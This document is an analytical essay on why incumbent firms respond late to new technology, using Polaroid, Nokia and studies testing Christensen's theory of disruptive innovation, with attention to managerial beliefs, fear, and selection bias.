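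### How beliefs determined what Polaroid could do

Tripsas and Gavetti's main argument is that managers' understanding of the business directs where a company looks for new skills, and therefore which skills it ends up with. Polaroid's managers believed in research, so they paid for laboratories and the company became very good at designing sensors. Because they did not believe in selling hardware for profit, the company remained weak at making electronics cheaply and bringing out new models quickly. According to routes2market, it also never built a sales force or distribution channels for digital products.

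Acting on a belief like this can produce evidence for it. Suppose a camera sells for $1,000 and costs Polaroid $620 to make, a margin of 38 percent. A company with long experience making cheap electronics might make it for $500 and earn 50 percent. Polaroid's managers would see their low margin as proof that hardware is a poor business, although part of the difference between the two margins would come from their earlier decision not to learn how to make hardware.

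The same belief helps explain which digital projects the managers did support. Helios was a printer for medical images, and hospitals that bought one had to keep buying Polaroid's film for it. Diagnostic Imaging's *Polaroid restructure business will cut overhead medical unit* reports that Polaroid showed Helios to radiologists in 1989, shipped a small version in 1993 and a larger one only in 1995. In 1996 Diagnostic Imaging reported that the digital imaging division, which included Helios, had lost $190 million the previous year. Davies gives a lower figure for digital imaging, $120 million to $130 million.

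Gavetti writes that senior managers won the argument and made the digital group switch from cameras to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. If he means Helios, the switch was less abrupt than his account suggests, because Polaroid had been working on it since at least 1989. By the time the camera prototype was ready, the two projects were competing for money and attention.

Polaroid later gave up making its own digital cameras. In February 1998 it announced a cheaper model that another company would assemble from a kit of Intel parts. According to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid Portable PC Camera (1998)*, Polaroid dropped the project and relied on outside suppliers for cheap cameras. Its managers' belief in consumables lasted longer. In WhatTheyThink's *Polaroid Announces Revolutionary Digital Printing Technologies*, an executive promised that two new printing technologies, Opal and Onyx,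 would use consumables with margins of 40 to 60 percent or more, and could bring Polaroid and its partners a billion dollars in revenue by 2005.

### What other firms thought a digital camera was

If beliefs shape products, companies from different industries should have built different digital cameras. *The influence of prior industry affiliation on framing in nascent industries* (Benner and Tripsas, 2012) examines the cameras that photography, computer and consumer electronics companies introduced between 1991 and 2006. According to *The Shaping of New Product Features*, a strategy+business summary of an earlier version of the paper, the data covered all 682 mass-market models that 83 firms sold in the United States.

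Photography companies treated the digital camera as a version of the ordinary film camera. They were the first to offer high resolution, optical zoom and removable storage, but fewer than half of them offered cameras that could make short movies until 2001. Consumer electronics companies, many of which made camcorders, added this feature two years earlier and also led in adding screens. Computer companies saw the camera as an accessory for a PC, so they added editing software and webcam functions but lagged in resolution and zoom. Firms also tended to copy others from their own industry and introduced similar features at about the same time.

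Some of these differences probably came from firms' existing skills. A camcorder manufacturer already knew how to record video, so it could add movies to a camera cheaply whatever its managers believed. The copying is better evidence of shared beliefs, although firms in the same industry may also have bought parts from the same suppliers. The differences faded as firms gained experience with unfamiliar features. If firms usually correct their beliefs about features within a few years, Polaroid held its belief about profits for an unusually long time, perhaps because it stayed out of the market where it could have tested that belief.

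### Chief executives' attention

Case studies such as Polaroid's can show how a belief delays a response, but not how often this happens. Eggers and Kaplan (2009), in *Cognition and Renewal*, tested the idea on communications technology companies that could enter the fiber-optics market. They used the words in chief executives' letters to shareholders to measure what the executives paid attention to.

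The study uses a hazard model to compare how likely different kinds of firm were to enter the market in a given year if they had not entered already. If 50 firms are still outside the market in January and 5 enter by December, the hazard for that year is 10 percent. Firms entered sooner when their chief executives paid attention to fiber optics and to the industry it would affect, and later when the executives paid attention to existing technologies. Attention to fiber optics may also have strengthened the effect of a firm's existing orientation toward the affected industry.

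A companion study, *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives* (Kaplan, 2008), followed 71 communications firms over time and tested whether managers' thinking, firms' capabilities and their incentives predicted later investment in optical technologies. Each did, independently of the other two. This is the best quantitative evidence that managers' thinking does not merely reflect the capabilities and incentives discussed in earlier sections. But capabilities and incentives are hard to measure, and if the measures miss part of a firm's incentives, the study may attribute the effect of that part to managers' attention.

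In both studies, the direction of cause and effect is also unclear. A chief executive whose company has already decided to enter fiber optics will mention it to shareholders, so attention would predict entry without causing it. Comparing this year's letter with next year's product launch does not solve the problem, because companies often decide years before they launch. Counting how often executives mention AI has the same weakness. A better test would be whether, after a chief executive died or retired for reasons unrelated to technology, a successor with different interests changed the date of entry.

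Managers' beliefs also change in response to events. *Navigating uncertainty in a nascent ecosystem* (Putra, 2025) describes a large telecommunications company entering the market for internet-connected devices. When events didn't match managers' expectations, they reinterpreted the market and changed their plans, sometimes trying to shape the market and sometimes adapting to it. A researcher who measured managers' attention only once in such a company could easily mistake a consequence of its strategy for a cause.

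Early entry was not necessarily good, either. The market for optical equipment crashed in 2001, and companies that had invested heavily suffered. A chief executive who kept writing about older technologies may have saved shareholders money by delaying entry.

### Arguments inside the company

People in the same company can hold conflicting beliefs, as Polaroid's quarrel over margins shows. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Kaplan studied such quarrels at a communications equipment manufacturer she called CommCorp. She conducted 80 interviews and observed 33 meetings over eight months in 2002, just after the crash. She used the term "framing contests" for employees' attempts to win support for their own interpretation of an ambiguous situation.

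In one contest, a senior scientist whom Kaplan called Hugh wanted CommCorp to invest aggressively in fiber-optic connections for consumers. His opponents doubted that optical technology had a future, that customers would want the connections, or that his design was the right one. Hugh walked out of one meeting because he felt unable to answer them. He and a colleague then presented the project in a way that provoked less opposition, and the company made a small investment in one product line.

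Kaplan argues that people cannot simply adopt whichever interpretation suits them, because their views come from their careers and their place in the company. But she also found that they wanted promotions, secure jobs and interesting projects. So belief can't be separated from self-interest in the contest at CommCorp as cleanly as the 71-firm study was designed to separate them. Kaplan and Henderson cite her fieldwork as evidence that incentives alone did not determine investment, a more modest claim that is easier to accept.

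The contest also doesn't show who was right. A small investment can be a cheap way to learn while demand is uncertain, or a compromise too small for anyone to learn from. CommCorp's managers could have told which theirs was by writing down what result would make them expand the project or close it.

People may also resist a technology because it conflicts with what they think their company is. Tripsas (2009), in *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of "The Digital Photography Company"*, defines an organization's identity as what insiders and outsiders see as its core. She calls a technology "identity-challenging" if it departs from what they expect of an organization with that identity. Employees may overlook such a technology because they notice what fits the identity. Outsiders can make the identity harder to change. Securities analysts may have done this at Kodak by ignoring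 its digital cameras.

Identity and beliefs about profit are hard to separate at Polaroid, because a camera that produced no instant print conflicted with both. Senior managers supported Helios, a medical imaging system, for years even though it had little to do with instant snapshots. Helios did use film, which suggests that they cared more about film than about snapshots. This evidence is weak because Polaroid already sold medical imaging products, so Helios may have fit the company's identity too.

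### Was Polaroid's belief wrong?

Comparing the 38 percent margin on digital cameras with the 70 percent margin on film was a bad argument against the cameras, even if both figures were right. A $1,000 camera with a 38 percent margin earns $380 at once. A customer who buys ten $10 packs of film a year at a 70 percent margin earns the company $70 a year, so it takes more than five years of film sales to match the camera. Film was also the wrong comparison because customers were already leaving it, and other companies were going to sell digital cameras whatever Polaroid did.

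The managers' conclusion was more reasonable than their argument. Polaroid would still have had to pay for research, marketing and head office out of the 38 percent margin, which was unlikely to last. If competition cut the camera's price from $1,000 to $700 while the cost of making it fell from $620 to $527, the margin would drop to about 25 percent. Kodak, which had a far better position in ordinary photography, won the American market for digital cameras and earned little from it, so Polaroid would probably have done no better.

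Polaroid also had some reason to trust consumables, since Hewlett-Packard was earning large profits from printer ink in the same years. The managers' mistake was probably to think that consumables are profitable in themselves. Polaroid's film had earned a 70 percent margin because patents kept everyone else from making it. But in hospitals, Polaroid had to compete with Kodak and other established suppliers of medical film.

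Polaroid's spending did not match its beliefs, which is the clearest sign that it made a mistake. If digital cameras were not worth selling, the company should have spent much less on developing them and kept the money for its shareholders or other businesses. If they were, it should have learned to make them cheaply. Instead, Polaroid paid for the research and neglected the manufacturing and sales that could have earned the money back. Avoiding this mistake might not have saved the company, because instant photography was declining.

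Documents from the early 1990s might show whether the managers were wrong to doubt cameras, if they recorded the prices, costs and sales the managers expected. The bankruptcy cannot show this. Managers who refused to look at market research were at fault even if their guess was good. It would also help to know whether the managers required the same return from every project. If they rejected a camera for earning only 38 percent but let Helios lose money year after year, they were applying their belief without checking it.

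A fair test would also include the other firms that considered selling consumer digital cameras around 1993. It would record what each firm's managers expected to earn from hardware, then compare later profits among firms with similar skills. Kodak's losses would support the view of Polaroid's managers, but the later success of Canon and Nikon would be evidence against it.

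## Fear and distorted information: Nokia and the smartphone

Polaroid's managers argued openly for years about whether digital cameras were worth selling. By contrast, many managers at Nokia, the Finnish company that dominated mobile phones in the 2000s, kept quiet about problems that were delaying its response to Apple's iPhone. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) argue that these managers kept quiet out of fear, and that Nokia's leaders therefore based their decisions on false reports.

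Nokia made about half of the smartphones sold in 2007. Its share then fell every year, but the market more than doubled by 2010, so Nokia still sold more smartphones that year than in 2007.

| Share of smartphone sales | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | 49% | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| BlackBerry | 10% | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Apple | 3% | 7% | 14% | 16% |
| HTC | 3% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
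| Samsung | Too small to report | 4% | 4% | 8% |

### What Nokia knew, and when

NDTV's *The iPhone killer Nokia that never was* reports that a Nokia team showed a phone with a color touch screen and a single button more than seven years before the iPhone. But the phone may have been only an idea in a presentation, so it is weak evidence of whether Nokia could have sold one.

The evidence that Nokia knew about the iPhone itself is better. A manager told Vuori and Huy that the company had fairly good specifications about a year in advance, and that an internal market review listed the lack of touch screens as Nokia's biggest competitive weakness. The chief executive, Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, forwarded the message to his subordinates, writing "Please take action on this." Another manager remembered him raising touch screens at every executive meeting after he took over in 2006. Vuori and Huy also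 saw confidential documents from the time confirming that top managers gave the issue high priority.

Some of Nokia's leaders also understood that the greater threat was software. One top manager recalled being shocked to hear in autumn 2005 that the iPhone would run iOS, which Apple had developed from its Mac operating system. The memory can't be exact, since Apple did not use the name iOS until 2010. Another remembered a 2007 talk in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that phones would become mere displays for services running elsewhere. The manager smiled for the audience but privately concluded that Google meant to make Nokia's main product less valuable.

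Apple (2007) announced the iPhone on January 9, 2007. According to 9to5Mac, a team of nine at Nokia prepared a presentation the next day in which they called it a serious competitor among expensive phones and said its touch screen might set a new standard. Android Authority's *Nokia knew to fear the iPhone all the way back in 2007* (2025) adds that the team proposed speeding up Nokia's touch software and undercutting Apple with mid-priced phones. The presentation became public only when Aalto University's *Nokia Design Archive* opened in January 2025.

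Nokia's top managers were already demanding touch-screen phones by then, which weakens 9to5Mac's suggestion that things could have gone differently if Nokia had listened to this team. Kallasvuo nonetheless told reporters in early 2007 that nothing he had seen from Apple required Nokia to change its thinking.

Nokia could not have known how quickly the iPhone would succeed. *iPhone but the jury is out*, written in 2007, described the phone as expensive, large and heavy, with no keyboard and no access to the faster 3G networks. The Nokia team was right at the time to list limited app support among the iPhone's weaknesses. Apple did not open its App Store until July 2008, after which apps became one of the iPhone's main strengths.

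### How fear distorted the reports

Vuori and Huy's study covers 2005 to 2010. They conducted 76 interviews between November 2012 and February 2014 with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. The interviews averaged about 80 minutes, and the researchers promised anonymity.

In this account, Nokia's top managers spent much of their time with customers, investors and competitors, and what they saw frightened them. They knew that Symbian, the operating system on Nokia's smartphones, would eventually need replacing, and that a new system called MeeGo would take years to develop. They also believed that a few bad quarters could cost them their jobs. One was afraid to admit publicly that Symbian was no good, because customers might stop buying the phones that used it. This fear of cannibalization affected what managers said as well as what they sold. They pressed their staff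 to produce new phones quickly without telling them how serious the threat was.

Middle managers, who ran the product and software units, therefore had little fear of Apple. Many thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G. They were afraid of their superiors. Interviewees described Jorma Ollila, chief executive until 2006 and chairman until 2012, as shouting at people in front of colleagues, and another executive as pounding a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off. Middle managers also feared one another, since a manager who exposed a colleague's problems could expect the same in return. Few other companies in Finland could offer them a comparable job.

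So middle managers promised what their superiors asked for and concealed delays. One recalled a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to make progress look better. Another said that his unit and a second unit both expected to miss a deadline, and his waited for the other to admit it first so that his could take an extra six weeks without blame. A software manager who objected to impossible schedules lost some of his responsibilities, because someone else always promised to meet those schedules.

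Top managers could not easily check these promises because none of them was a software expert. They came to believe Nokia could keep launching phones and still have time to fix its software. The company ran 40 to 50 product programs a year, and software developers had to adapt Symbian to each new phone instead of rebuilding it. Every addition made the system harder to maintain, which caused more delays for middle managers to hide.

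One top manager explained how the false reports influenced decisions. Phones came out one or two years late, but people always described them as one or two months from completion. If a thorough repair of the software takes six months and the next phone is two months away, the repair will delay the phone by four months, so launching first seems sensible. If the phone is really eighteen months away, the repair could be finished a year before the launch and might even bring it forward. An executive who is always told "two months" will keep postponing the repair, and each decision will look reasonable.

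Nokia's leaders may therefore have done their best with the information they had, but the company still underreacted. Its engineers knew how far behind the software was, so the firm could have known too.

Vuori and Huy insist that people who spoke of fear meant the emotion, not just self-interest. When they went back to 27 interviewees to check, 22 confirmed this. One middle manager compared hiding a problem to putting off a visit to the dentist, knowing that the delay would only make things worse. But a manager who had seen honest colleagues lose their responsibilities would also have had a good reason to stay silent without feeling afraid. The interviews can't separate the two motives, and a company that stopped punishing people for bad news would weaken both.

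### Three late phones

Nokia launched the N95, a smartphone without a touch screen, in March 2007. The company had compromised on the software to finish the phone on time, but the N95 still became its most profitable phone ever. That success probably made Nokia's software look better than it was.

Nokia's first touch-screen phone, the 5800, came out in October 2008. It cost less than the iPhone and sold well, but software problems had delayed it by about a year and a half. Without the delay, it would have come out around the same time as the first iPhone.

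The N97, released in June 2009, is the best evidence that top managers had been misinformed. Nokia promoted it as a phone that would change how people thought about mobile devices. One top manager said it did not work, and another said the problems came as a complete surprise. Executives who had knowingly accepted the faults to meet a deadline would not have been surprised, though they might have told the researchers they were, to protect their reputations.

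The N8, launched in October 2010, fits the theory less well. Nokia tested it extensively, found repeatedly that it was not good enough and delayed it by about a year. The bad news did reach the top, but by then Nokia had little time to act on it. The delays helped persuade the board to replace Kallasvuo in September 2010 with Stephen Elop from Microsoft. In February 2011 Elop chose Microsoft's Windows Phone software for Nokia's smartphones, but it also failed to win many customers.

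### Old software, reorganizations and missing apps

Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues offer the main alternative explanation in *The Curse of Agility*. They interviewed 28 former Nokia executives and industry experts, seeking people with technical backgrounds and long experience. They argue that Nokia kept Symbian for too long, and that in 2010 it too quickly abandoned Maemo, a promising newer system, to develop MeeGo with the chip manufacturer Intel. When Elop arrived, Symbian was out of date and MeeGo was not ready.

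Symbian had been an excellent system for the phones of the early 2000s because it needed little memory and power. But its parts depended heavily on one another, and many versions worked only on particular phones. Around 2007, Nokia's managers also had to choose between a processor suited to expensive phones and one that kept costs down. They chose the cheaper one for most models, so Nokia tried to match its rivals' features with slower chips.

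Christensen and Bower's theory of budgets can explain the choice of processor without fear. Inexpensive phones brought in most of Nokia's revenue, so the theory would predict this sort of decision even if everyone reported honestly. Nokia's quarterly presentations also fit this explanation. According to Disruptive Innovation's *Nokia quarterly presentations 2007-2010*, they kept stressing the strength of an ever larger range of products.

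The effects of Nokia's frequent reorganizations are harder to separate from those of fear. The company wanted to be able to change direction quickly, which management writers called "strategic agility". Lamberg and colleagues found that the result was slow decisions at the top and rivalry between units developing different systems. Around 2007 the best engineers applied to work on Maemo, which weakened Symbian. Vuori and Huy's interviewees remembered the same reorganizations as frightening, because people had to reapply for their own jobs. Reorganizing may therefore have harmed the software both directly and by discouraging honesty. South China Morning Post's *Why the mighty fail* also dates the start of Nokia's strategic crisis to before Apple or Google entered the market.

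Apps made the technical problems much more damaging. Suppose an app costs 30,000 to write or adapt for each version of an operating system, and earns 1,000 for every million people who can use it. One system has 100 million users, divided equally among five incompatible versions. Another has 40 million users on a single version. A developer would earn 40,000 from the smaller system, a profit of 10,000, but only 20,000 from each version of the larger one, a loss of 10,000 each time. The developer would therefore write the app for the smaller system, where it would attract more users, who would attract more developers. Nokia had the most smartphone users in 2008, but its many versions of Symbian made that lead worth much less to developers.

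This cycle can ruin a company even if all its managers are honest. It also helps explain why other established manufacturers did badly. Between 2007 and 2010, Nokia's share of all mobile phones, including simple ones, fell from 38 to 29 percent, while Motorola's fell from 14 to 2 percent and Sony Ericsson's from 9 to 3 percent. Samsung's share rose from 13 to 18 percent, and the company later prospered with Google's Android software. But Motorola also adopted Android, so Nokia would not necessarily have done well with it.

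Platform economics explains why a delay of a year or two was so damaging, and fear may explain part of the delay. If the reports they received had been honest, Nokia's leaders might have learned in 2007 that they could not repair Symbian in time. They could then have moved to Maemo or Android while Nokia still had the most users and the money to pay developers. They might still have failed, but their odds would have been better than in 2011.

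### BlackBerry and Apple

The Canadian company behind the BlackBerry, a phone with a small keyboard that was popular for business email, also lost its market. Its share of smartphone sales doubled to 21 percent by 2009 before it began to fall. Mezha.Media reports that BlackBerry's co-founder Mike Lazaridis did not believe the iPhone would succeed without a physical keyboard. If so, he misjudged what customers wanted, whereas Nokia's leaders got that right but misjudged their own software. BlackBerry did not launch its new operating system, BlackBerry 10, until January 2013, when most developers were already writing apps for Apple and Android devices.

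BlackBerry's decline suggests that a phone manufacturer could fail in much the same way without Nokia's culture of fear, although employees there may also have communicated bad news poorly. Apple shows that a company can succeed in spite of fear. Vuori and Huy acknowledge that Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, was notorious for frightening his managers. They suggest that the fear did less harm because he understood the product. He spent part of every day for six months helping to refine the iPhone's display, so his staff could not easily mislead him about it.

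If this is right, fear does the most damage when leaders cannot independently check what they hear. Software is harder to check than most products because a demonstration can look finished when much of the work remains. Executives of AI companies who rely on staff to report incidents may have a similar problem.

### What interviews after the failure can show

By the time Vuori and Huy began their interviews, everyone knew that Nokia had lost to Apple and Android. They tried to limit the effects of hindsight by asking about specific events and comparing how people at different levels of the company described them. They also found evidence from 2007, before the outcome was clear. A Finnish newspaper reported that year that fear was driving Nokia employees to join unions, and a consultant's report named a lack of courage as a particular problem.

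These sources make it likely that many people at Nokia were afraid, but they do not establish that fear caused the failure. One manager had been discussing fear with colleagues since the late 1990s, when Nokia was on its way to dominating the industry, so fear alone cannot explain why the company did well in one decade and badly in the next. Vuori and Huy could answer that fear became dangerous only when competition shifted to software, which Nokia's leaders did not understand.

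Agreement between top and middle managers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups can use the same explanation to excuse themselves. Top managers can say their staff misled them, and middle managers can say they knew the truth but were afraid to speak. When Vuori and Huy sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers, 34 of the 37 who replied agreed. The 294 who did not reply may have found the explanation less convincing.

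Lamberg and colleagues argue that all research on Nokia will remain tentative until scholars can use the company's archives. That includes their own study, for which they sought out technical experts, who were likely to remember technical mistakes. Schedules and progress reports would be most useful. If a progress report listed "two months" where the engineers' own records listed "a year", and a decision to postpone work on Symbian followed, that would be much stronger evidence than anyone's memory.

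### A new board and the move to networks

*Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) compares how Nokia's leaders made decisions from 2007 to 2010 with how they made them in 2012 and 2013. The study draws on 121 interviews, and the interviewees included six board members. Seventy-six of the interviews were also used in the earlier study, so the two studies are not independent.

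During the first period, the board did little to make top managers consider alternatives. Managers remembered formal presentations with a few questions and little debate. One said that influential board members had told employees not to touch an iPhone or even mention it. When consultants hired to study the iPhone warned about it, top managers dismissed their ideas.

Risto Siilasmaa, who became chairman in 2012, introduced rules for discussion, including "assume the best of intentions in the actions of others." If a board member attacked someone in a meeting, Siilasmaa spoke to the member privately afterward, and one member apologized in front of everyone at the next meeting. Presentations to the board began to include a slide on what kept the chief executive up at night, which made reporting bad news routine.

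The board also insisted on seeing several options and would not let tired managers drop the less attractive ones. Outside consultants and bankers analyzed the options because they were less attached to the phone business, and sometimes two firms studied the same option. In spring 2012, Nokia's leaders considered what would happen if Microsoft began making its own devices, and that summer Microsoft announced the Surface tablet.

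These analyses gradually ruled out the options that managers preferred. Microsoft would have gained no clear benefit from giving Nokia more help. Switching to Android looked hopeless even if Nokia sold its network and mapping businesses to pay for it. An investment bank then concluded that the smartphone business, which managers had regarded as the company's most valuable asset, had negative value because nobody could stop its losses.

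Nokia chose an option that hardly anyone had liked at first. It owned half of Nokia Siemens Networks, which made equipment for telephone companies, and had been trying to get rid of it for seven years. In 2013 Nokia bought the other half from Siemens for $2.2 billion and agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft for $7.2 billion. Nokia's market value rose from about $6 billion in June 2012 to $25 billion in December 2013.

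The sale was clearly good for Nokia's shareholders, especially since Microsoft soon wrote off most of what it had paid. It is less clear that the new rules led to the sale. By 2012 two smartphone strategies had failed and Nokia's leaders were discussing bankruptcy, which would have made almost any board more open to selling. The company also had a new chief executive and an interested buyer. Nokia had also sold dozens of businesses before it had these rules, during a crisis in the early 1990s, to concentrate on phones and networks. Ollila, whom interviewees later blamed for the culture of fear, was chief executive for much of that time.

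The two studies also describe the earlier failure differently. In the first, top managers saw the threat clearly and made reasonable decisions based on false reports. In the second, they avoided thinking about the threat and rejected warnings. Both accounts may be true of different people or different years, but they call for different remedies. Leaders who receive false reports need better information, while leaders in denial need someone with the authority to make them face the information they have.

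Nokia's board mainly provided the second remedy. Vuori and Huy show that top managers became more willing to discuss bad news with the board, but they do not show that middle managers became more honest with top managers. Middle managers' honesty may have mattered less because of the outside analysts, whose information did not have to pass through people who were afraid to report it. The analysts could tell Nokia's leaders that the phone business was losing money, but by then it was too late to build a competitive phone.

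To catch the problem in 2007, Nokia would have needed someone at the top who could judge unfinished software, or independent testers who reported directly to the board. One of its top managers later concluded that a technology company should not appoint a chief executive who understands the technology only through numbers.

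## How often established firms really respond too late

Business writers often claim that established firms systematically respond too late to new technology. The examples of Kodak, Polaroid and Nokia cannot show this, because these firms are famous for having failed. The claim might mean that most established firms respond too late, or only that they respond too late more often than too early. The second could be true even if most of them respond well, and testing it requires counting the firms that moved too early as well as those that moved too late.

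### What a collection of failures can show

Suppose 100 incumbents face a new technology, and 80 of them require every new project to meet a strict profit target. Ten years later, 20 of the 100 have failed.

| | Failed | Survived | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict profit target (80 firms) | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| No strict target (20 firms) | 4 | 16 | 20% |

Strict targets were as common among the survivors as among the 20 failures, at 80 percent of each group, and firms without them failed just as often. A researcher who studies only the failures will find strict targets at 16 of them and may conclude that strict targets ruin companies. This is selection bias, because the choice of cases makes an unrelated trait look like a cause. Strict targets could still be harmful in some other industry, but a sample of only failures could not show that either.

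Selection bias affects forecasts too, because people forget the ones that proved wrong. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh recall that Christensen and Bower warned disk-drive manufacturers against neglecting 1.8-inch drives. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, Christensen and Bower replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against." Marks was right. The larger 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives went on to dominate the industry, and manufacturers eventually stopped making the 1.8-inch size. In 2003 Christensen and Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging, but better scanners confined it to more specialized uses such as prenatal care. Scanner manufacturers that ignored this prediction were right to do so, but books about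 companies that failed to respond to new technology leave them out.

### How well Christensen's own cases fit

King and Baatartogtokh also tested whether the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books on disruption had four elements of his theory. They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each example, and did not mention disruption until the end of the conversation.

| Element | Cases, out of 77 |
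|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents struggled as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The theory's least supported claim was that incumbents give customers more than they need. When asked whether surgery had become better than patients needed before less invasive methods arrived, one expert wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death".

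Critics of Christensen often quote the result that only 7 of the 77 cases, or 9 percent, fit his theory. That figure measures how well the theory fits, not how often incumbents respond too late. Joshua Gans pointed out in *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (Digitopoly, 2015) that the test takes a very literal view of the theory. Only the last two elements matter for lateness. If 47 cases had one and 48 had the other, then between 18 and 47 had both. So in 23 to 61 percent of the cases, incumbents could have responded but didn't, and then struggled. The share among incumbents in general is probably lower, since Christensen and Raynor chose these cases to illustrate their theory.

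A firm may also be able to respond but lack a good reason to. One expert on airlines argued that an established carrier would have needed different planes, workers, airports and gates to copy the low-cost airlines. An expert on corporate strategy said that "on average, managers make the right choices." He said firms with the right abilities tended to adopt disruptive innovations, while weaker ones earned what they could from a declining business.

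Newcomers can also win because there are more of them. King and Baatartogtokh think this happened in at least 30 percent of the cases. Suppose 10 incumbents and 90 newcomers each try a different way of selling on the internet, and all 100 are equally likely to find the best one. A newcomer will win nine times out of ten, even though the incumbents were just as quick and able. Anyone who sees only the winner may think the incumbents were slow.

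Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, one of Christensen's defenders, objected in *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (2016) that the theory has more than four elements and that King and Baatartogtokh had consulted only 79 experts about 77 industries. With about one expert per case, any single verdict could easily be wrong. The overall result is more reliable, because correcting random mistakes would be unlikely to turn the 17 cases of excessive improvement into a majority.

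Christensen and colleagues add that the theory concerns the loss of industry leadership more than the death of firms, so counting survivors can miss what it predicts. They also argue that some exceptions support it. Hewlett-Packard led the market for laser printers and then for the cheaper inkjet printers that threatened them, but it did so by setting up a separate unit, which is the theory's recommended approach. That is a fair point, but it leaves few outcomes that could count against the theory, since an incumbent would have to succeed without a separate unit to do so.

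Predictions made in advance are a better test because nobody can pick them after seeing how they turned out. Christensen and two co-authors published predictions about six industries in 2004, and later events matched four of them. This is weak evidence, since coin tosses would get at least four of six right about a third of the time. Raynor also used the theory to predict which of 48 new businesses launched inside Intel would survive, without knowing the results, and did significantly better than chance. Students' predictions also improved after they learned the basics of the theory. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that survival is a crude measure of success. Still, these tests suggest that people can use the theory to identify risky projects, even though it is a poor guide to what most incumbents will do.

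### Samples that include the successes

A fairer test starts with a list of innovations or firms and includes the incumbents that did well. *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000), by Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis, does this for 93 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. They found that large, established firms were often among the most active radical innovators, contrary to the common view that such innovations come from small outsiders. Newcomers and small firms led before the Second World War, but large incumbents introduced most of the innovations after it.

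This shows that incumbents can innovate but not that most of them respond in time. A count of innovations leaves out firms that did nothing, so if one of ten incumbents launches a new technology first, it counts as an incumbent's success even if the other nine are late.

The best data on firms that did nothing come from the disk drive industry. In *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002), King and Tucci followed nearly every manufacturer in the world, 174 in all, from 1976 to 1995, as the industry moved from 14-inch drives to 8-inch, 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch ones. They found that the manufacturers that had sold the most old drives were the most likely to enter the next market, contrary to the idea that experience makes firms rigid. A manufacturer with experience one standard deviation above average had nearly twice the average manufacturer's odds of entering in a given year.

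They also estimated what would have happened if firms had chosen differently. Typical entrants to the 5.25-inch market could expect to sell about 87,000 drives, compared with 6,000 if they had stayed out. Firms that stayed out sold about 3,000 and would have sold 18,000 by entering. These estimates leave out the cost of entering and the fall in prices if every firm had entered. The less experienced firms may have missed an opportunity, or they may have known they could not afford it.

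These findings are compatible with Igami's evidence that incumbents adopted new drives later than entrants, because King and Tucci compared incumbents with one another. An experienced incumbent could be quicker than an inexperienced one and still be slower than a new company. Their results are also weak evidence about the few market leaders that Christensen and Bower studied. King and Tucci found no significant evidence that the top five firms in each generation were slower, but their sample of leaders was too small to rule this out.

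Whether incumbents in the disk-drive industry look strong or weak depends on which firms a researcher counts. Eight of the ten largest manufacturers in 1995 had started out in an earlier size of drive, so most of the leading firms were incumbents. But of the 17 firms from 1976, only IBM was left.

Results also differ by industry, depending on whether entrants need the incumbents' complementary assets. In the four industries that Rothaermel and Hill studied, entrants could sell personal computers and steel from small electric furnaces without the incumbents' help. But they needed drug companies' sales forces for biotechnology and telephone companies' switching networks for mobile calls, and incumbents in those two industries generally did better. Drug companies formed an average of 78 alliances a year after the change and telephone companies 53, compared with five for computer companies and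 six for steel companies. Small steel mills went from nothing to half of American steel sales in 30 years, and many of the old steel companies went bankrupt. Those losses don't show that the old companies responded late, because a firm that owns nothing an entrant needs may do badly however quickly it acts.

Birkinshaw's study comes closest to showing how often established firms respond too late, because he did not choose his 58 companies by how they fared. They came from pharmaceuticals, electricity, cars, film, newspapers and retail banking. Most survived or merged, and all the retail banks prospered, while most online-only banks failed. The drug, car and electricity companies adopted new technology at very different speeds. By 2020, for example, hybrid and electric vehicles made up 21 percent of Toyota's sales and 2 percent of Ford's. But Birkinshaw found no company in these three industries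 that had suffered from staying out of the new technology permanently.

Survival is a low standard, however. The newspapers survived with low and uneven profits, and a company can survive through a merger after its shareholders have lost most of their money. Birkinshaw also chose large, well-known firms, which could survive more mistakes than a typical incumbent. The outcome for the car companies was still unknown in 2020. His sample is good evidence that slow responses are seldom fatal to large firms, but weaker evidence that the firms responded at the right time.

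In 2018, J.P. Eggers and a colleague, Park, reviewed research on how incumbents respond to new technology. They concentrated on why some incumbents adapt and others do not, which is a more useful question than whether incumbents as a group are slow. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, Eggers said that many incumbents in his data were very willing to invest in potentially radical technologies. According to an excerpt in NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, they are typically very successful when they do. Part of that success may be another selection effect, since firms are more likely to invest where they expect to do well. For instance, *When dinosaurs fly* (2018), a study of image sensors, found that large firms could renew themselves if they had related technologies and in-house users for the sensors.

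### Responding too early

Firms can also lose money by taking a forecast too seriously. Three of the six film studios in Birkinshaw's sample made large investments in the internet between 1993 and 2000. News Corporation bought the online service Delphi and sold it three years later. Disney assembled a network of websites and closed it in 2001 at a loss of $800 million. Time Warner combined with AOL in a $165 billion deal that took nine years to undo. All three correctly expected people to get their entertainment over the internet, but home connections were not fast enough for films until about 2005. Kodak's purchase of Sterling Drug was also a large and early response to the eventual decline of film.

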